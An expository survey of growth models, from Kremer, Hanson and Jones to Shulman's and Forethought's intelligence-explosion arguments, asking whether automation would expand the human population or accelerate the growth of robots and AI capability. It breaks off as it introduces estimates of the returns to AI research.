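# Self-replicating and self-improving machines as drivers of growth in population and AI capability

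## The two expectations and where they come from

A self-replicating machine is a machine, factory or whole industry that makes a working copy of itself. A computer program does the equivalent when it starts another running copy of itself. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly use "self-improving machine" to mean an AI system that does some of the work of designing better AI systems. Both ideas began in mathematics and engineering, and economists have since used them to ask how fast an economy could grow if machines supplied its labour.

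Two expectations have come out of that question. The first is that an economy run by AI and robots would be so productive that the human population could grow quickly. The second is that once machines build machines and AI systems improve AI systems, technological change would speed up and the number of robots and running AI programs would multiply. The two are easy to confuse because both start from the same automated economy, but they then depend on different steps, so good evidence for one can be irrelevant to the other.

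### What each expectation needs

The expectation that population will grow assumes four steps in sequence. Machines produce plenty, the gains reach households in general and not only the machines' owners, raising children comes to take little money and little of parents' time, and people choose to have more children. A tenfold rise in output would not raise births if the income went to people who already had all the children they wanted.

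The expectation about machines is that they will make more machines, more machines will do more research, and research will produce better machines, which will build and do research faster. Copying alone gives a constant growth rate. An industry that builds a full duplicate of itself every year doubles every year, even if nobody improves a design. The growth rate rises only if research keeps shortening the copying time or raising what each machine can do. Growth is called hyperbolic when its rate rises with the size of the thing growing, so that each doubling takes less time than the last.

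An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical output once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves. Recursive self-improvement is feedback in which more capable AI systems help improve AI faster. An intelligence explosion is a period when that feedback is strong enough for AI capability to grow at an increasing rate.

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked through the machine expectation in unusual detail, discuss how much AI must speed up AI research for growth to become explosive. Shulman said a fax machine might raise office productivity by 0.1%, which isn't enough, even if the fax company's own engineers use one. He looks instead for the point at which AI raises the output of AI researchers by 50% or 100%. Software progress that used to take eight months then takes four, and the resulting systems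 give a larger boost in the next round.

In his illustration, each doubling of software efficiency takes perhaps 25% to 35% more effort than the one before, but the improved software also doubles the effective AI workforce. Each doubling therefore takes about two-thirds as long as the last (1.3 divided by 2 is 0.65), until the software nears the best that the hardware allows. The result depends on the 25% to 35% figure, which is a rough guess. If the effort needed doubled each time, each doubling would take as long as the last.

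### Three populations

"Population" in these arguments can mean people, robots, or AI copies, which are running instances of an AI model. Different factors limit each, so their possible growth rates differ enormously.

The easiest way to compare the two expectations is by doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, which is about 0.69 divided by its continuous yearly growth rate. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), Shulman put the ceiling on human population growth through ordinary reproduction at around 4% a year, a doubling time of about 17 years. At that rate, eight billion people would become 16 billion in 17 years and 50 billion in about 46. A quantity that doubled every month would grow roughly 4,000-fold in a year.

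Biology limits how fast the human population can grow, and money does not raise that limit much. Adding more people does not shorten the nine months of a pregnancy, and the baby then needs many years to grow up. Shulman contrasts people with octopuses, which can lay hundreds of eggs and so face a far higher limit.

Human population growth is well below the ceiling because people have fewer children than they could. Demographers call the change that led to this the demographic transition. Women in poor farming societies had many children, but many of the children died, so populations grew slowly. Better food, sanitation and medicine then cut death rates. Birth rates stayed high for some decades, so populations grew rapidly, until birth rates also fell and growth slowed.

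The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population level in the long run. The podcast hosts Rodriguez and Wiblin say the rate is now below 1.5 in many wealthy countries, which would eventually halve the population every 60 years. This is consistent with a simple calculation. At a rate of 1.5, each generation is nearly 30% smaller than the last, so the population falls by about half in two generations, or some 60 years. They also say that fertility has fallen 4.5 times faster worldwide since 2016 than in the decade before.

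Past experience counts against the expectation that machines will drive population growth. As hundreds of millions of households became wealthier, they had fewer children. Wealth may not have been the cause. Schooling and contraception changed in the same period, and the income parents gave up to spend time raising children rose. Studies of births try to separate these effects. Machines could ease some of these pressures but not others.

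Robots face no such ceiling. Their growth is limited by materials, energy, and the time a factory needs to make the equivalent of itself. Shulman, talking to Patel, defined the doubling time of an automated industry as the time in which its computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment produce an equal set. He distinguished this from the financial payback time, which can be much shorter. A chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars and does work worth $100 an hour earns back its price within weeks, without having produced another chip. He expects physical doubling to take less than a year at first and later a matter of months. That estimate depends on cost reductions of tenfold or more, which he thinks larger scale and AI labour would bring.

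No self-replicating industry exists to measure. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, wrote that factories in which robots build other robots had never existed outside fiction, although the idea of machines that make machines is about four centuries old. They distinguish replicators that only copy themselves from "maker-replicators", which also produce useful goods as they copy. An economy would need maker-replicators with high closure. Closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that a replicating system makes itself. A plant where robots assemble new robots from purchased motors and chips has low closure, and it can grow no faster than its suppliers.

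AI copies are the easiest of the three to multiply. Training a model is slow and expensive, but duplicating the finished software costs almost nothing. Each running copy needs chips and power, so these limit the number of copies, rather than training. Twice as many computers can run twice as many copies.

The number of copies is also a poor measure of how much work they do. Patel asked whether a million AI researchers meant a million literal copies, and Shulman answered that he often meant an "effective population", the number of people needed to get the same result. A company might use its extra chips to run one larger, more capable model instead of more copies. Weak systems might have to run thousands of times to do the work of one person.

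Shulman used the available energy to estimate, for 80,000 Hours, how far the machine populations could outgrow the human one. Sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere carries about 2 × 10^17 watts. Harvesting 5% or 10% of it would give each person now alive about a million watts. A human brain uses 20 watts and a body about 100, so machines as efficient as biology could run either 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI per person or 10,000 human-sized robots, but not both, since each would use the whole million watts. Both figures assume an efficiency that engineers would still have to reach. With 50 billion people on the planet, each person's share of the energy would fall to about a sixth.

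### Where the machine argument comes from

The expectation about machines has a long written history, and each of its main authors added a different piece. Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. *Darwin Among the Machines* described machines as a new kind of life that was evolving quickly and might one day rule over people. Butler's machines improved but could not self-replicate. He expected them to keep humans as servants, partly because they would need human help to reproduce.

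In the 1940s, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need in order to build a copy of itself. If the machine works from a complete description of itself, that description seems to need to contain a description of itself, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's solution has four parts. A constructor builds whatever machine a description specifies. A copier duplicates any description without interpreting it. A controller runs the other two in the right order. The fourth part is a description of the first three, but not of itself. To reproduce the machine, the controller has the constructor build a new constructor, copier and controller from the description. It then has the copier duplicate the description, puts the duplicate into the new machine and starts that machine. The offspring has all four parts and can repeat the process.

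The machine both follows the description as instructions and copies it as plain data, and this double use ends the regress. Biologists later established that living cells use DNA in the same two ways. The scheme also allows improvement, because a change in the description passes to every descendant.

Von Neumann proved that self-replication is logically possible. His automaton lived on an imaginary grid of cells, each of which could switch between a fixed set of states, and it never ran short of parts or power. Real replicators have to mine and refine materials and generate power, as engineers found when they sketched a self-copying lunar factory for NASA in 1980. Von Neumann did not address closure, which is whether a machine can produce everything it needs to copy itself, or how fast it could do so.

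In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

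The steps are valid, but they don't specify how large each improvement is or how much work it takes. Improvements can continue forever and still approach a ceiling if each is half as large as the last. They can also slow down because each takes more work than the one before. Good's starting point is probably also too late. Shulman told Patel that by the time a system equals people in every respect, an intelligence explosion would already be well under way, so it has to begin with a weaker system. A system with clear weaknesses could start it if it did enough of the research cheaply enough.

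Economists joined in afterwards. Robin Hanson, for one, built a growth model in which machine intelligence substitutes for human workers.

### Who expects more people

The expectation that the human population will grow has no comparable literature. People cite Shulman's argument about robot nannies, a hope about families from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a figure of 50 billion people from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Of the three, only Andreessen predicts a larger human population in his writing.

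In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) declares that the planet is "dramatically underpopulated" and that the global population can "quite easily expand to 50 billion people or more". He takes his reason from the economist Julian Simon, who called people "the ultimate resource". In this view, more people have more ideas, more ideas bring more abundance, and abundance supports more people. This feedback loop is much like the machine one, but with humans as the researchers.

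But Andreessen gives no date for the 50 billion and doesn't explain why people would have larger families, even though he writes near the beginning of the manifesto that developed societies are depopulating all over the world. Read strictly, his claim is about how many people a rich planet could support and doesn't address how many children its people would want.

Altman's remark is milder than its reputation. In August 2025 the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath told him that the world was having fewer children and asked about the future of marriage, religion and kids. According to The Singju Post's transcript, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on How to Win When AI Changes Everything* (2025), Altman replied that he hoped family and community would become far more important after AGI, when people would have more abundance and more time. Business Today's *‘–2% interest rates’* (2025) also reported this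 as a hope. Altman did not predict more births. He also said he was not sure why family and community had declined, and without knowing the cause there is little ground for thinking abundance would reverse the decline.

In the same conversation, Altman said he expects redistribution to increase as society gets richer, and he mentioned sovereign wealth funds, a universal basic income and sharing out AI computing power. According to The Singju Post, he did not know which would prevail and expected countries to differ.

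Shulman's robot-nanny argument is the most careful of the three, but it addresses a different question. He was answering economists who doubt that automation could bring explosive growth, meaning growth in world output of about 30% a year or more. They argue that people will always want other people to do certain work, above all child care, and that this work will hold back the rest of the economy. Shulman asked 80,000 Hours' listeners to suppose that robotics and AI were mature and consider what parents want from a nanny.

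Parents want a carer who is available, and a robot nanny can attend to one child day and night, while human carers would have to work in shifts. They want skill, and the robot would draw on experience with millions of other children. They also want safety and a say in how the child is cared for, and they could even set how far the child bonds with the nanny and how far with them. The robot's care would also be almost free. If incomes are roughly equal, an hour of another person's care costs about what a parent earns in an hour, and few people would work all day and night to buy a worse service.

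This is a strong answer to the objection if one grants the technology, which Shulman agrees does not exist. It may underrate how parents feel. Rodriguez and Wiblin describe Wiblin asking people about a "supernanny" whom the child finds more enriching and enjoyable; about half called it good parenting and about half called it bad. The argument supports only one step from machines to more births, the claim that child-rearing would become cheap. Shulman does not say that parents with robot nannies would have more children.

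Later in his conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he does discuss falling births, noting that human fertility is often below replacement and that a simple extrapolation ends in extinction. He thinks this will obviously not happen, partly because AI systems will replicate extremely fast and pay back the cost of their own creation. The growing population in that answer consists of AI copies.

Shulman describes one way the human population could still grow. Some societies or families could choose to have many members with fewer resources each, while others chose the reverse. If the preference for large families persisted across generations, a small minority who held it could eventually outnumber everyone else. The population could then grow without the average person having to want more children. Shulman raises this possibility for minds in general, both human and artificial, without giving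 a date or number. Human population growth would still be limited to about 4% a year.

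## Economic growth models in which machines replace workers

A growth model is a small set of equations. Some describe how output depends on its inputs, usually people, machines and technology, and others describe how those inputs depend on output. The models relevant to the two expectations differ mainly in which inputs grow when output grows, and this largely determines whether growth stays steady, speeds up or dies away.

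### People who have ideas

The oldest loop runs on human beings. The economist Michael Kremer published a simple version of it in 1993. It starts with production on a fixed amount of land:

Y = A × L^a

Here Y is yearly output, A is the level of technology and L is the number of people. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 because each extra farmer on the same fields adds less than the one before.

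Population then adjusts to output. Let m be the output that keeps one person alive. People who produce more than m raise more surviving children, and their number grows until output per person has fallen back to m:

Y / L = m

Together the two equations give L^(1−a) = A/m. When technology improves by 1%, the land can feed about 1/(1−a)% more people, or 2% more if a is one half.

Finally, people have ideas. Everyone can use an invention once somebody has made it, so a population twice as large, with twice as many inventors, improves its technology at twice the rate:

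growth rate of A = c × L

The constant c measures how inventive the average person is. Population grows 1/(1−a) times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is also proportional to its size:

growth rate of L = k × L, where k = c/(1−a)

The solution is L = 1/(k × (T − t)), where L is the population, t is the year and T is a fixed future date. This is hyperbolic growth. If the population takes 200 years to double, it takes 100 years to double again, then 50, then 25, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 400 years before T. The formula gives an infinite population at T, which nobody takes literally. Economists disagree about how well the curve fits the rough population estimates for the distant past.

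The loop broke when people in the richest countries began having fewer children as output rose. Davidson (2021) dates this to around 1880 in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. In Kremer's equations, Y/L = m no longer holds. Output per person rises above m and stays there, and L depends on how many children parents choose to have. If L stops growing, c × L is constant, and technology improves at a steady pace instead of accelerating. Output per person in the leading economies has in fact grown at a roughly constant 2% a year since 1900.

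But the number of researchers grew exponentially over much of that time, and on Kremer's assumption growth should have sped up. Economists therefore use a more general research equation, which Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the whole field, take as their starting point:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × R^λ

The left side is the yearly addition to technology. R is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ is positive if existing technology helps with new discoveries, and negative if the easy discoveries have gone. As long as φ is below 1, technology settles into growing r times as fast as the number of researchers, where

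r = λ / (1 − φ)

Here, r is the returns to research, the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that φ is about −2. If λ is 1, r is then one third, so a research workforce growing at 3% a year improves technology by only 1% a year. Once the population stops growing and no more people can move into research, progress dwindles. Davidson considers such stagnation highly plausible this century unless something other than people starts doing the research.

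### Machines that do the work

In an ordinary economy, extra machines cannot make up for missing people for long. With a fixed workforce, each new machine adds less than the last, because everyone already has their hands full. Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much:

Y = A × K

K is the value of all capital, including factories, computers and robots, and A is now the yearly output from each unit of it. If owners reinvest a share s of output and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, then

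growth rate = s × A − δ

Suppose capital is worth three years of output, so that A is one third, and 5% of capital wears out each year. If 20% of output is reinvested, the economy grows by 0.2 × 0.333 − 0.05, or about 1.7% a year, and doubles in about 41 years. If all output is reinvested, it grows by about 28% a year and doubles in under two and a half years, but nothing is left for consumption.

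Whether replacing workers makes growth explosive depends on how much capital it takes to replace them. At a 20% reinvestment rate, growth reaches 30% a year only if capital is worth about seven months of output instead of three years. Estimates of how fast an automated industry could copy itself are, in effect, estimates of this ratio of capital to output.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, model AI systems as labour and assume that technology does not improve. Growth still exceeds 30% a year if the equipment for one AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output reinvested. Using chip prices of the time and an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, they put this cost at about $15,000. At that price, reinvesting 20% of output is enough. The United States, by their figures, has about $424,000 of capital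 for each person in its workforce, far more than the cost of equipping an AI worker.

The weak point is the estimate of the brain's computing power. A higher figure from the same source, 10^16 operations a second, raises the cost from $15,000 to $150,000, and the economy would then have to reinvest all of its output. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at the prices they used, though they expected chip prices to keep halving about every two and a half years. They also left out the cost of robot bodies. An industrial robot costs around $100,000, far more than their $15,000 estimate.

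Robots must also be able to do the work of making robots. Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray worked out the condition for this in a model that Trammell and Korinek simplify. A robot may be less useful in a robot factory than elsewhere, replacing only part of a worker, but given plenty of equipment it must still produce more than one new robot before it wears out. Mookherjee and Ray call this the von Neumann singularity condition, and it applies the idea of closure to labour instead of parts. If the condition fails, robot factories still need people. Robots then raise output to a higher level, where growth stops, even if they can do every job outside those factories.

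Growth also speeds up if A rises, because the growth rate contains s × A. Ordinary technical progress is enough to raise A, whoever does the research, but it can be slow. In the example with 20% reinvested, A would have to become about five times larger for growth to reach 30% a year. That takes about 165 years if A grows 1% a year, and about 17 years if it grows 10% a year.

### Machines that also do research

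Machines could do the research as well. Let capital take the place of researchers, with a fixed fraction of it in laboratories, and let production use some inputs that machines cannot supply:

Y = A × K^a
dA/dt = θ × A^φ × K^λ

The exponent a now measures how much output depends on inputs that investment can increase. It equals 1 if machines can supply every input and is less than 1 if land or human labour is still necessary.

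Suppose capital grows by 1%. Research eventually turns that into an improvement in technology of r%, with r = λ/(1−φ) as before. Output rises by r% through better technology and by a% through the extra capital. If r + a is greater than 1, output has grown by more than capital did. Owners reinvest a constant share of output, so capital grows faster in the next round, and output faster still. Growth accelerates if

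a + r > 1

and fades if the sum is below 1.

Capital earns roughly a third of income today, so a is about one third. Since r is also about one third, their sum is two thirds, below the 1 needed for the loop between machines and ideas to sustain itself. If machines did all the work people do now, a would approach 1 and the sum would be about four thirds. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32 for r, which puts the threshold for a at 0.68. If a is exactly 1, any positive r is enough, however hard new ideas are to find.

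Davidson describes a version of Kremer's loop with AI systems in place of people. More ideas lead to more output, which leads to more AI systems, which produce more ideas. Falling birth rates ended the original loop because parents stopped turning extra output into extra people. Investors, however, have good reason to keep turning output into machines as long as the machines are profitable.

The condition is easier to meet than one might expect, but it depends on r and a, which were both measured in an economy run by people. The estimate of r comes from the productivity of the whole United States, and r may be quite different for AI software. The value of a can fall if land or energy becomes scarce as the economy grows. Erdil and Besiroglu noted that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people now use, and that towns cover only 1.5 million of 100 million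 square kilometres of habitable land. They concluded that output could grow at least a hundredfold before land or energy constrained it. At 30% a year, a hundredfold increase takes about 18 years, so these limits would allow a period of explosive growth before ending it.

### Hanson's population of machine minds

Robin Hanson's model asks what happens to wages and to the number of workers when computers become cheap enough to do human jobs. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, writes output as

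Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, with L = H + U

L is labour, which can come from humans (H) or from machine minds (U). M stands for ordinary computers, which help workers without replacing them, and K for all other capital. The exponents α, β and γ measure the importance of each input. They add up to less than 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Hanson assumes that A changes at a fixed rate, as do the human population and the price of computers, and that nothing in the economy affects these rates.

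At first computers are expensive and U is zero. Write p for the rate at which computer prices fall. The economy's growth rate is

(growth of A + α × growth of H + γ × p) / (1 − β − γ)

Eventually a machine mind costs less than the wages it can earn, and investors start making them. Labour then becomes one more thing that gets cheaper along with computers. In the formula, α stops multiplying the growth of the human population and joins γ in multiplying p:

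(growth of A + (α + γ) × p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35%. The first formula then gives growth of (1 + 0.375 + 0.69)/0.48, or 4.3% a year. The second gives (1 + 9.36)/0.23, or 45% a year, which doubles world output about every 18 months.

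The number of machine minds grows even faster than output. Investors keep adding minds until the last one earns only enough to repay its cost. That cost halves every two years, so earnings per mind do too. Since output grows at 45% a year while output per mind shrinks at 35%, the number of minds must grow at about 80%, doubling roughly every ten months. After six years, about 120 times as many minds produce about 15 times as much in total, so each produces about an eighth as much as a mind did at the start. Hanson calls this Malthusian. It is Kremer's second equation with machine minds in place of people and a subsistence level that keeps falling.

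Human wages fall just as fast because people now compete with machines for the same jobs. Hanson notes that wages could drop below what a person needs to live on.

Most of the 45% comes from the term for falling computer prices, which supplies 9.36 of the 10.36 in the numerator. Hanson assumes that these prices keep halving every two years and that a machine mind costs nothing but computer hardware. He also assumes that investors can build new machines instantly. He defended such an abrupt change by citing his own projection from past growth, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one to two years. When that date passed, the world economy was still growing at its usual few per cent.

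He tested a variation in which customers insist on human beings for some services, so that work only people can do keeps an exponent of 0.05. Output then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages rise along with output instead of collapsing.

### The tasks that machines cannot do

In Hanson's equation, that remainder can't slow growth much because the inputs can replace one another fairly easily. Many economists think this misrepresents the economy, because making a car or treating a patient takes many separate tasks, and doing one of them a million times better helps little if another still takes as long as before.

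The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. For n equally important tasks, with X₁ to Xₙ the amount done of each, the usual formula is

Y = [ (X₁^e + X₂^e + … + Xₙ^e) / n ]^(1/e), where e = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is below 1, the exponent e is negative. A task done in enormous quantity then contributes a term close to zero, and the scarce tasks determine the total. For example, with two tasks and a σ of one half, e is −1. One unit of each task gives an output of 1, and ten units of one task with one unit of the other give about 1.8. As the amount of the first task grows without limit, output approaches 2.

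Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used this formula to explain how growth could stay so steady through two centuries of automation. In their model, as Trammell and Korinek present it, machines take over a constant fraction q of the remaining human tasks each year. If σ is below 1 and there is enough saving, output per person grows at a constant rate of q/(1 − σ). With σ at one half, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives 2% growth, close to the historical figure. Automation can continue indefinitely and approach completion without growth speeding up, because the workers it frees concentrate on a shrinking set of tasks that still limits output. The economy becomes the Y = A × K kind only when machines can do every task.

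Charles Jones has since made this his main reason for expecting slow change. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. He calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

In the preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate how much output would rise if machines did some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. Output is multiplied by (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)), where f is the share of the economy made up of the other tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of US output, so infinite software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5. Infinite productivity in cognitive tasks worth a third of output would add less than 20% if σ is 0.3,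 the value they prefer.

From the same starting point, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that automating 90% of tasks raises output a hundredfold if σ is one half, whereas Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a tenfold rise. The results differ because Jones and Tonetti keep the amount done of the remaining tasks unchanged, while Erdil and Besiroglu move all the freed workers and equipment into those tasks, which multiplies output by a further 1/f.

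| Tasks automated without limit | σ | Freed resources stay idle | Freed resources move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| One third | 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

The right-hand column seems the better guide to the long run, since people who lose their jobs usually look for others. It is still an upper limit, because not every programmer can become a nurse or an electrician and no machine has infinite productivity. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers. They also accept that if a quarter of tasks could not be automated and σ were about one third, the bottleneck could well prevent explosive growth.

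The growth rate depends as much on how quickly a gain arrives as on its size. A hundredfold gain gives 30% growth a year if it arrives within about 18 years, but less than 10% a year if it takes 50. Erdil and Besiroglu expect automation to take at most 30 or 40 years, with the gains concentrated towards the end because the last tasks to be automated are the ones that were limiting everything else.

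Jones and Tonetti also ran a full simulation in which firms do reassign their workers, and in which automating research speeds up the next round of automation. If AI continues the pattern of the US private sector since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last human tasks. For the slower case, Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about the very long run: that 3% of tasks can never be automated, that human tasks dwindle but never vanish, and that machines eventually do everything. The three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

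Their measurements rest on weak evidence, as they acknowledge by calling one of them "heroic". They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period. Based on its answers, machines in the private sector improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did at theirs. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that lower bound drops to 0.1 points.

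The value of σ is no more certain. Erdil and Besiroglu take their value from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which give a range of 0.45 to 0.87. But Jones and Tonetti point out that once firms can choose which tasks to automate, this is a different quantity from the elasticity between tasks. Nobody has measured either quantity for an economy in which machines do most of the work.

Davidson counts non-automated tasks among the serious objections and finds some of the objections partly convincing. He replies that steady growth since 1900 is weak evidence against a future acceleration. The models that explain steady growth rely on the fact that investment could not increase labour, and advanced AI would remove that restriction. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, while Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at about even. Trammell and Korinek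 add that many economists rule out explosive growth in advance by using only models that produce constant growth.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by a critic of Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because its author expects automation to come sooner. The equations can't settle when automation will come, because they take its pace as given or extrapolate it from the past.

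### Who owns the machines, and who has children

In Hanson's model, wages collapse while the economy grows at 45% a year. Human incomes can still rise rapidly, but only if people keep owning a constant fraction of the capital, including machine minds. If they do, and the human population grows at 1.5% a year, income per person rises by more than 40% a year. People who own no capital and live on wages get poorer every year.

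Workers fare better in some other models. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, wages keep rising even as labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero, because each worker has ever more machines to work with. If the substitutes are perfect, wages stagnate or fall. If land is also scarce and nothing can replace it, nearly all income goes to landowners. In the version of Jones and Tonetti's simulation where people always do 3% of tasks, the machines' share of income eventually falls to zero, because people do the scarce work and their pay reflects that. Ownership therefore matters most in the cases where growth is fastest, while slow growth with permanent bottlenecks would spread income through wages without redistribution.

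Who owns capital can also affect growth. Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff built a model in which the young live on wages and save half of them, while the old live on their investments. Better robots raise the income of the old at first but cut the wages of the young, who then invest less, and output ends up lower than before. Trammell and Korinek report the counter-argument that people who live on capital save more than people who live on wages, which would reverse the result. Either way, the young lose in this model, and they are also the people deciding whether to have children.

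None of these models explains how many children people choose to have. Hanson fixes human population growth at 1.5% a year and states that he does not model fertility. Jones and Tonetti fix it at 1%. Trammell and Korinek mostly hold the population constant or let it grow at a set rate. Only Kremer's model makes births depend on output, and it does so by assumption, for societies living close to subsistence. A modeller who wanted automation to increase the human population would have to assume the same link, although it has not held in any country that has become rich.

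In the machine models, economic growth does not depend on human population growth. Andreessen's case for 50 billion people relies on a loop like Kremer's, but Hanson's formula for the period after machine minds arrive does not include human population growth. Changing his assumed population growth rate from 1.5% to −1% a year still leaves the economy growing at 45% a year.

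## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

A chip factory takes years to build, but new software can run on existing chips the day developers finish it. Several groups have therefore modelled AI research on its own, to see whether AI systems could speed up their own improvement before robots or new factories had much effect on the rest of the economy.

### Why r has to exceed one

These models reuse the research equation from the growth models:

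dA/dt = θ × A^φ × R^λ

A now stands for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a given set of chips can do with it. R is still the amount of research labour. When people do the research, R depends on hiring. When AI copies do it, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same chips. With H for the stock of chips,

R = A × H

Putting this into the research equation and dividing by A gives

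growth rate of A = θ × H^λ × A^(φ + λ − 1)

If the stock of chips is constant, only the last term changes. The growth rate rises as software improves if φ + λ is greater than 1, and falls if it is less than 1. Equivalently, it rises if the returns to research, r = λ/(1 − φ), are greater than 1, and falls if they are less than 1.

In the simplest form of the model, φ is zero and λ equals r. Going from two units of efficiency to four then takes twice as large an improvement as going from one to two, but twice as many copies are at work, and they produce improvements 2^r times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the one before. This ratio is 0.87 at r = 1.2 and 1.23 at r = 0.7.

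| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Third | 9.1 | 12 | 18.2 |
| Fourth | 7.9 | 12 | 22.4 |
| Fifth | 6.9 | 12 | 27.6 |
| Total for a 32-fold improvement | 46 months | 60 months | 95 months |

If the r = 1.2 column continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 93 months, though the software would reach the limit of what the chips allow before then. Shulman's guess that each doubling takes 25% to 35% more effort than the last is much more optimistic. It implies an r of 2.3 to 3.1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research.

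Automation could achieve a lot even if r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.7, software has been doubling in efficiency every year, and automation suddenly makes research ten times as fast. The next doubling takes 1.2 months, and each one after that takes 1.23 times as long as the last. The pace falls back to about one doubling a year only after eleven doublings. Those doublings make the software about 2,000 times as efficient and take less than four years, instead of the eleven they would have taken without automation.

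*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar threshold as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. This number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Above 1, the effects of small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. AI research could cross this threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration. In the table, the second doubling at r = 1.2 is less than two months shorter than the first, a difference that would be hard to detect with today's measures of software efficiency.

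The equation also assumes that each improvement helps with the next one immediately, but developers may first have to train a new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) focuses on this delay, the generation time. Capability cannot become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential. If each generation takes three months, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 8 and so on, the growth rate keeps rising but capability is finite at every date.

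### Software, chip designs and chip factories

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI systems write better AI software, design better chips, or help to produce more chips. Forethought expects companies to automate the software loop first and chip production last. The software loop also has the shortest delay, which is the time needed to train new models. Chip production has the longest because it requires new fabrication plants.

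The loops reinforce one another because the amount of AI labour depends on the product of software efficiency, chip performance and the number of chips. Suppose that doubling research effort brings 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.4 doublings of chip performance. Neither loop is strong enough to accelerate growth alone, but together they give 1.1 doublings of AI labour for each doubling of effort, so growth accelerates. The acceleration is slower than it would be from a software loop strong enough on its own, because better chips have to be manufactured before they can be used.

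Forethought uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for an acceleration that needs only better software. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs better chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion needs both of these and more chip production. The full-stack explosion overlaps with the industrial explosion, because AI systems would have to get factories built.

Research effort can also grow without any of these loops, as long as companies keep buying chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the computing power used to train leading models has multiplied by about 4.5 each year since 2010, while better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI systems supply as much research labour as people do, total research effort would grow far faster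 than it ever has.

This argument holds even if r is not above 1, as long as the spending continues. The growth figure is also imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval for 2022 to 2024 of 1.5 to 11.8 times a year.

### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r from past growth rates. While software improves at a steady pace,

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

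The most complete collection of figures for both comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from 1.5 times, for the early training of small models, to 10 times for the whole process of building a model. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two to three times a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3 times. Dividing the growth rates (as logarithms) gives these values of r:

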